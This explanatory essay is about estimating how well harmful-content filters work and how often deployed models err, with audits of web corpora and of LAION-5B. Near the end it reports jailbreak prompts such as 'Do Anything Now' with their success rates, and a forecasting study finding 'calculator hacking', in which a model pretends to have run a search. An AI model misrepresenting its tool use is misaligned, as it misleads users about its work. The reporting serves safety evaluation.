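Active learning makes a better classifier, but the prompts it selects don't have the same share of harmful text as all prompts. To estimate the share in all prompts, a developer must record each prompt's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Markov and colleagues adjusted their sampling to increase variety, not to estimate this share. They also kept a group of randomly chosen prompts in every round. If the classifier confidently scores a kind of harmful text as safe, that text can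 enter the labelled data only through random selection.

The same weakness affects their checks on the annotators. For each category, auditors reviewed ten samples that annotators had labelled as undesirable and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The second group can reveal harmful text that the annotators missed. Random samples would have been less informative, because almost all of them would have been harmless and the auditors would have agreed with nearly every label. But the audit can't reveal harmful text that both the annotators and the classifier missed.

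### Comparing independent detectors

A developer can also test the filter with a different kind of detector. Suppose a keyword search finds 500,000 of the million harmful documents in the example, and the filter has removed 450,000 of these. The filter's recall on the documents the search found is 90%. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, its recall on all harmful documents is also 90%, and the total number of harmful documents is

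(found by filter × found by search) / found by both = (900,000 × 500,000) / 450,000 = 1,000,000

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a later catch. For documents, people have to remove the false alarms from all three counts before using the formula, or estimate from samples how many false alarms each count contains.

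The formula overestimates recall when the detectors miss the same documents. Suppose the 100,000 documents that the filter misses are all written in coded slang, which the keyword search misses too. The search still finds 500,000 harmful documents, but now the filter has removed all of them. The formula gives a total of 900,000 and a recall of 100%. Using more detectors doesn't solve this if they learned from similar examples, so even the image collection that Friedrich and colleagues cleaned with four classifiers may have contained unsafe pictures that all four missed.

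Detectors can also differ so much that their results are hard to combine. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, randomly sampled 1% of the files in a Common Crawl release from late 2020. They kept 5,835,339 pages after selecting by language and searched them for hate speech with three detectors. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of the pages, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%.

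The three methods produced similar totals but identified different instances of hate speech, so the totals are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. The word list mostly found slurs. The older classifier also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages the neural network flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The share of pages flagged by at least one method could be anywhere from 6.4% to 15.6%, depending on how much the results overlap.

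The word list's figure also depends heavily on the threshold. Luccioni and Viviano counted a page if it contained at least three listed terms. The share would have been 17.8% with a threshold of one term and 1.2% with a threshold of ten. They read some of the flagged pages but did not measure how often any method was wrong. With nearly 6 million pages, chance error is tiny, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the detectors.

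They also tested a common quality filter, which scores pages by how predictable they are to a model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 3.11% of the lowest-quality third and 0.42% of the highest-quality third. But the neural network flagged hate speech on 5.66% of pages in the lowest third and 5.77% in the highest. Fluent hate speech can pass a quality filter, so a developer can't assume that it removes harmful text.

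### When reviewers disagree

All these methods assume that a person can tell whether a document is harmful. Where harmful text is rare, even careful reviewers can distort the result. If they wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless documents as harmful, a check of 3,000 kept documents would produce about three false finds and 0.3 genuine ones. The developer would then estimate that the filter had missed about 1.1 million harmful documents, which is more harmful documents than the whole corpus contains. Someone therefore has to check every find again.

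Reviewers may also disagree because the definition is unclear. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used two experts at Microsoft, each with more than five years' experience, to label web pages for five kinds of harm. Their alpha was 0.77, so they disagreed about 23% as often as chance would predict. If they had only sorted pages into harmful and harmless, and a third of the pages had been harmful, chance disagreement would be 44%, and the experts would have disagreed on about one page in ten. Two specialists at one company, working from the same instructions, probably agree more than two members of the public would.

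Disagreement also depends on the task. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), volunteers judged whether lines of web text were in the right language and, for bilingual collections, whether the translation was correct. On one bilingual collection, people who did not speak the language well agreed with proficient speakers on 79% of the lines when choosing only between correct and incorrect, and on 66% when choosing among six labels. Agreement on the simpler choice was 96% for Bambara but only 64% for Turkish. On a collection without translations, agreement averaged 98% even with all six labels.

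Definitions also vary between cultures and over time. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a page recommending head massages, which could offend readers in cultures that consider the head sacred. A claim about a new disease may be a reasonable guess one month and misinformation a year later, so its label can go out of date. "I will kill you" counts as violence under OpenAI's definitions but may be unobjectionable in a novel. A developer can therefore measure recall only against a specific definition, as certain people applied it at a certain time.

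The choice of definition can change an estimate by more than any sampling error. Mendu and colleagues count 2.1% of C4's pages as toxic. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4's text when they filtered it with Perspective API at a common cut-off. Their figure is higher partly because their version of C4 included pages that its word list normally deletes. Mendu and colleagues also have a separate category, "topical", for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as news reports and advice on preventing suicide.

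### Tests on familiar text

Classifiers usually look best on text that resembles their training data. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Jigsaw's Perspective API, and each scored higher than the other on its own company's labels. The score summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On hateful text labelled according to OpenAI's definitions, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 and Perspective API 0.69. On toxic comments labelled by Jigsaw, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.93 and Perspective API 0.98.

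The difference can be much larger when the kind of text changes. Most public training examples are short and come from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while the prompts OpenAI receives are often long. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored only 0.06 at finding self-harm in real prompts. After the team added specially written examples and 60,000 labelled real prompts, the score rose to 0.62.

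Classifiers can also learn false associations from unbalanced examples. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the words "black women" as hateful. Models also sometimes treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were. These mistakes would have raised a classifier's score on a test set with the same imbalance.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. Mendu and colleagues wrote a detailed prompt for classifying web pages and refined it using GPT-4o. On 491 pages labelled by the two experts, GPT-4o with this prompt found 79% of the toxic pages. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 27B found 23% and a model based on DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Perspective API found 51%, partly because it was not built to detect some of the harms, such as misinformation.

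The team then trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on labels from GPT-4o. Tested on more labels from GPT-4o, it had 88% precision and 81% recall. These figures measure how well it imitates GPT-4o. If HarmFormer finds 81% of what GPT-4o would flag, and GPT-4o finds 79% of what the experts would, HarmFormer's recall by the experts' standard could be closer to 64%. On a separate OpenAI test set of single sentences, its precision fell to 64% and its recall rose slightly to 84%.

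### What audits of web text found

For their audit, Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3 million English web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

| Source | All toxic pages | Sexual | Self-harm | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

FineWeb's filters seem to remove much of the pornography but leave other harmful content. They also remove many shopping pages, which raises the share of news and health pages and therefore of topical pages.

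A developer who trusts the figures for precision and recall can correct such a count:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

For Common Crawl, this gives 4.1% × 0.87 / 0.79, or 4.5%. But the 87% precision was measured on the 491 test pages, about a third of which were toxic. Toxic pages are much rarer among random web pages, so precision there could be lower. If it were 50%, the same formula would give 2.6%. Estimates for individual categories are less certain than the totals. Only 12 of the test pages promoted self-harm, and GPT-4o found about ten of them, which is consistent with a true recall from roughly 52% to 98%.

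The true recall may also be lower than 79%, because harmful pages could be excluded before the test. To find enough harmful pages, the team first ran a broader prompt on a million random pages and drew most of the test pages from the roughly 50,000 it selected. Any harmful pages it missed could not enter the test. The team had checked the broader prompt on about 200 pages found through search engines, and it missed none, but search engines are likely to return obvious examples of a harmful subject. The study reports no human check of the other 950,000 pages.

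Small random samples work much better when errors are common. Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to help check five web-based collections, taking 100 random lines for each language they checked, 205 samples in all. A native speaker could check 100 clear English lines in under two minutes, while someone unfamiliar with a language could need two hours. In 87 of the samples, fewer than half the lines were usable, and in 15 none were. By the rule of three, if none of the 100 lines are usable, at most about 3% of the collection's text in that language is usable, so the sample is precise enough to justify rejecting that text.

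Their results also show why nobody had reported the problem earlier. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, 72% of lines were correct when every audited language counted equally, but 93% when each counted in proportion to its size. A check of the whole collection would have covered mostly English and other large languages. Yet much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. The researchers wanted an upper limit on quality, so they told volunteers to be forgiving, and the true error rates are probably higher. They also chose mainly small languages, so the averages don't describe all the languages in the collections.

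When the team filtered the worst bilingual collections with better language-identification software, the median share of lines in the right languages rose from 14% to 44%, but the software also discarded more than three-quarters of the good lines.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The Stanford Internet Observatory searched for much rarer material in LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.8 billion links to images with their captions. Developers used parts of the list to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Observatory found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The confirmed images amount to about 1 in 5.8 million entries, which is too rare to measure with a random sample.

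Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several searches instead. He began with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares image fingerprints with those of known abuse images and can match images that have been slightly altered. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed the matches, since the researchers could not legally view them. Thiel then searched LAION-5B for entries similar to the confirmed ones and tested those too. He also used a classifier designed to recognise new abuse images, and a list of exact fingerprints from the American clearing house.

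The 1,008 confirmed images are a lower bound for several reasons. *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (The Register, 2023) reports that the study examined about 32 million entries, or 0.6% of the list. About 30% of the links it checked no longer worked, though some of those images may have been available when developers downloaded them for training. Matching against known images finds only what child-protection organisations have already recorded, and the reviewers could not always tell a person's age. In an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. The 3,226 suspected images may include false alarms, so they are not a lower bound in the same sense.

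The organisation behind the list disputes the higher guesses. LAION (2024) compared its entries with more than 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, and with Thiel's own list. It removed 2,236 matching links and called this a strict upper bound, since many of them were probably dead. But the bound covers only working links to material those organisations already knew about in July 2024. LAION also used exact fingerprints, which miss an image if any detail of it has changed. Dead links still matter when working out what an earlier model learned from.

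LAION's figures allow a rough version of the overlap calculation. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, Thiel's matched 1,714 and the British list 18. Since these add up to 2,861 but only 2,236 links were distinct, about 620 must have been on both of the large lists. If the two lists were independent, the total would be

(1,129 × 1,714) / 620 ≈ 3,100

This would mean nearly 900 links were on neither list. The lists were not independent, because the Canadian centre had reviewed Thiel's findings. That probably increased the overlap and made the estimate too low. On the other hand, some of the matched links may not lead to illegal images.

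When LAION republished the list, it removed the entries that matched the fingerprints and also every entry that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious keywords, about 65 million in total. Only a tiny fraction of these can have been known abuse images, but the broad removal also made those images harder to identify. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 matching links, anyone could have compared the old list with the new one to get a directory of abuse images.

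## Estimating errors on inputs nobody has sampled

A developer who knows how often a filter is wrong still doesn't know how often the finished model will be wrong in use. The model's error rate is usually measured as an average over the inputs in a test set, so it describes what users will experience only if they send a similar mix of inputs.

Suppose a developer divides prompts into English and other languages. The overall error rate is

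overall error = English share × error in English + other share × error in other languages

The table applies this to two mixes. English accounts for 92% of the exchanges in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger log in which English accounts for 53%. These percentages are real, but the error rates for the two models are invented.

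| | Error in English | Error in other languages | Overall error, ShareGPT mix | Overall error, WildChat mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 12% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| Model B | 6% | 8% | 6.2% | 6.9% |

Model A does better than the other model on the ShareGPT mix of prompts and worse on the WildChat mix. The two do equally well when a third of the prompts are in other languages.

A developer who has measured both groups can recalculate the overall error for any mix, as long as the error within each group stays the same. That error may change if, for example, the "other" prompts shift from French to Gujarati. If no test covers a group, its error rate is unknown. If 5% of prompts come from such a group and Model A is wrong on 4.6% of the rest, its overall error could be anywhere from 4.4% to 9.4%. It therefore helps to know what share of users' prompts comes from untested groups.

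### The Good–Turing estimate

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a way to estimate this and gave Alan Turing much of the credit. Good wrote mainly about animals. If a random sample contains N animals, and n₁ species appear in it exactly once, then

chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a developer logs 10,000 prompts and finds 2,500 kinds of request that appear only once. The chance that the next prompt is of a new kind is about 2,500 / 10,000, or 25%.

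To see why, suppose we remove one prompt from the log of 10,000. Its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it appears once in the whole log, which is true of 2,500 prompts. The next prompt should therefore be of a new kind about 25% of the time, provided it comes from the same population.

Chance variation is a minor problem with 10,000 prompts. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If the prompts are independent, a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that the true unseen share has less than a 2% chance of exceeding its expected value by two or more percentage points.

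Good's method can also estimate how much use comes from kinds of request that the developer has seen only once. If 900 kinds appear exactly twice, the kinds that appear once make up about 2 × 900 / 10,000, or 18%, of all use. A good answer to the single example of a kind is weak evidence that the model handles that kind well.

The overall error rate can still be estimated when 25% of prompts are of unseen kinds, because the kinds that appear once stand in for those that don't appear. Suppose the model fails on 12% of the 2,500 prompts whose kind appears once and on 4% of the other 7,500. Its overall error is 6%, and its error on unseen kinds is probably about 12%, the same as on kinds that appear once. If the developer then fixes every failure on the logged kinds and tests the model on the same kinds again, the measured error is zero. But if the fixes don't carry over to new kinds, the model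 still fails on 25% × 12%, or 3%, of all prompts.

### What breaks the estimate

The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If only identical prompts count as the same kind, nearly every long prompt is new and the estimate approaches 100%. With 25 broad topics, a log of 10,000 prompts would probably contain each one many times, and the estimate would be 0%. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) used a language model to label climate texts with topics in its own words and then merge similar topics, which reduced the number of topics to between 1.6% and 6.7% of the original. Ideally, two prompts would count as the same kind if the model tends to get both right or both wrong, but a developer would already have to know the errors to group prompts that way.

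Good also assumed a random sample from one population, but users change as the product changes. If a developer lets a model search people's files, the model will receive requests that nobody could have made before. Logs can also change for less obvious reasons. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a later version of WildChat, reports huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of the log. It uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity.

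Prompts from one person often resemble each other, so they aren't independent. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded 3,099 network addresses that had about 220 conversations each, while the addresses it kept averaged 1.4. If a few users supply much of a log, 10,000 prompts contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. *Just Wing It* (2024) cites conditions under which the Good–Turing estimate still works when each item depends on the one before, but a developer would have to check that its log meets them.

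People who search for failures don't choose their prompts at random. Zhao and colleagues found that many WildChat jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, were exact copies of text circulating online. One called "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times and produced flagged output in 16% of cases, while "JailMommy" appeared 274 times and did so in 71%. A prompt that no ordinary user would write can become common once someone posts it.

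This also limits forecasts of how many failures a product will cause. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the chance of failure by the number of uses, so a 0.01% chance gives 1,000 expected failures in 10 million uses. The calculation assumes that uses are independent and conditions are fixed, and it doesn't cover people who adapt their prompts to make the model fail.

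### How prediction varies across 546 kinds of text

A developer can't list every kind of input but can test many. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured how well models predict text from 546 domains, including Reddit forums, academic fields and programming languages. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each, varying only the corpus. Their measure, perplexity, is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

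The three models trained only on Common Crawl text performed extremely poorly on some domains. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of arXiv papers, and the RefinedWeb model had a perplexity of 21,652 on programs in Max, a language for making music. The other three models were trained on corpora, including The Pile, that combine web text with curated sources such as academic papers. Their performance varied less across domains, although one of them often got worse at the very end of training.

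A single average can hide such a gap. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 15 on each of 99 domains and 391,171 on one more, with equal amounts of text from each. Averaging the loss over all the text gives a perplexity of about 17, which looks good despite the failure on one domain. Averaging the 100 perplexities gives about 3,900, which hides how well the model does on the other 99.

These gaps aren't error rates on tasks. The same model could have a perplexity of only 14 on another collection of academic papers that overlaps with the arXiv one. The arXiv collection contains a lot of formatting code, which C4's filters may have removed from the training text, so the model probably had more trouble with the format than with the science. Paloma also covers only English and computer code. It includes tweets in African American English as a starting point for comparing dialects, but these can't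 represent everything speakers of the dialect write.

### How real conversations differ from benchmarks

Conversation logs come closer to what users will send. Zhao and colleagues published about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Users' messages averaged 296 tokens, compared with 94 in ShareGPT. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing or other assistance, while only 6% asked for facts and 6% for mathematics. Benchmark prompts are also more formal. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) compares them to standardised tests and technical documents, whereas users often write informally and leave out context.

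Liu and colleagues compared about 6,000 questions that people had asked chatbots about climate change with ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models wrote from textbooks. As much as 60% of the benchmark's questions were factual lookups, about 40 percentage points more than among the real questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked about policy and energy, which the benchmark barely covered. The difference in the type of request remained when the researchers compared only questions about atmospheric science, so reweighting the benchmark's topics wouldn't be enough to correct it. The study covers one benchmark in two versions, and half its real questions came from a French climate chatbot.

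Logs also leave people out. WildChat's users had found a free service on Hugging Face and accepted that others would read their conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) narrowed this sample further by using only the English conversations, 46% of the total, and dropping those tagged as explicit or adversarial and those the chatbot immediately refused. Any failure rate from that sample describes ordinary requests in English to models from 2023 and 2024. For other groups, a developer needs separate tests, such as *Prosa* (2026), which uses real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese.

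### Forecasting errors before a release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether old conversations can predict a new model's errors. The researchers, at OpenAI, cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the team ran the same checks on real conversations and compared the rates:

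error factor = the larger of (predicted / actual) and (actual / predicted)

Across three releases, the factor averaged 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with the older, public WildChat. Outsiders can therefore make rough forecasts without OpenAI's private data.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2.

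The simulation itself contributed more to the largest errors than changes in what users asked. The team had GPT-5.4 answer both old and new conversations in the same simulated setting, and estimated that the change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect that most of the remaining error came from generating the test replies with different software from the real product's.

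The rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations. They also warn that a sample of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

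### A bound on error after the inputs change

Learning theory offers a guarantee for a changed mix of inputs, but under strict conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used on someone else's. In simplified form, their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

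Here ε_S(h) is the error rate of filter h on the source, the email it learned from, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target, the new user's email. The divergence term, half of d(S, T), is the largest difference between source and target in how often two filters of the same type disagree. If some pair disagrees on 2% of the old email and 12% of the new, this term is at least 10 percentage points. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single filter of that type can achieve. With a source error of 4%, a divergence term of 10 points and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 17%.

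The proof compares h with h*, the filter with the lowest combined error on the source and target. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these limits shows that the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the combined error of h*.

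A chatbot developer can rarely calculate these terms. An open-ended request may have many good answers, so a yes-or-no error rate doesn't suit it. Finding λ requires the target error rates that the developer is trying to predict. Estimating the divergence requires a sample of target inputs, which the developer can't collect for prompts that users will write next year.

Even with such a sample, Ben-David and colleagues must add a correction for chance. It grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 100 and 10,000 inputs from each side, the correction at 95% confidence is about 178 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. A million inputs from each side would reduce the correction to about 22 points, but large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions.

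The divergence can also be large because of differences that hardly affect errors. Williams and colleagues had a language model distinguish tests from real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of each group of tests and mistook 5.4% of the real conversations for tests. If the available classifiers included this detector and one that always answers "no", the divergence term would be at least 93 points. But the detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions, and format may make little difference to how often a model is wrong.

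Similar inputs don't guarantee a low error either. In the earlier example of the date "04/07", if everyone in the source means April and everyone in the target means July, the prompts can be identical and the divergence zero. But a classifier that is always right about the month in the source is always wrong in the target, so λ is 100%.

### What each kind of corpus offers

The corpus affects how often a model is wrong on each kind of input, but a developer can't learn from either a curated or a web-scale corpus how often users will send each kind.

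With a curated corpus, the developer can list the sources and identify many of the gaps. A hospital could restrict a model trained on medical letters to summarising such letters, and use software to reject other requests. It would then need to test the model only on a narrow range of inputs. If the same model answered questions from the public, the gaps would matter much more, and the list of sources wouldn't show how often the model was wrong on questions the corpus didn't cover.

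A web-scale corpus leaves out fewer kinds of text, so a model trained on it is more likely to have seen something like an unusual prompt. However, the developer usually doesn't know how much of each kind remains after filtering. Paloma's most extreme gaps were in models trained only on filtered web crawls, so a general assistant probably needs curated sources as well. Its developer would still have to measure errors separately for each known group of users and draw a new random sample of prompts whenever the product changes.
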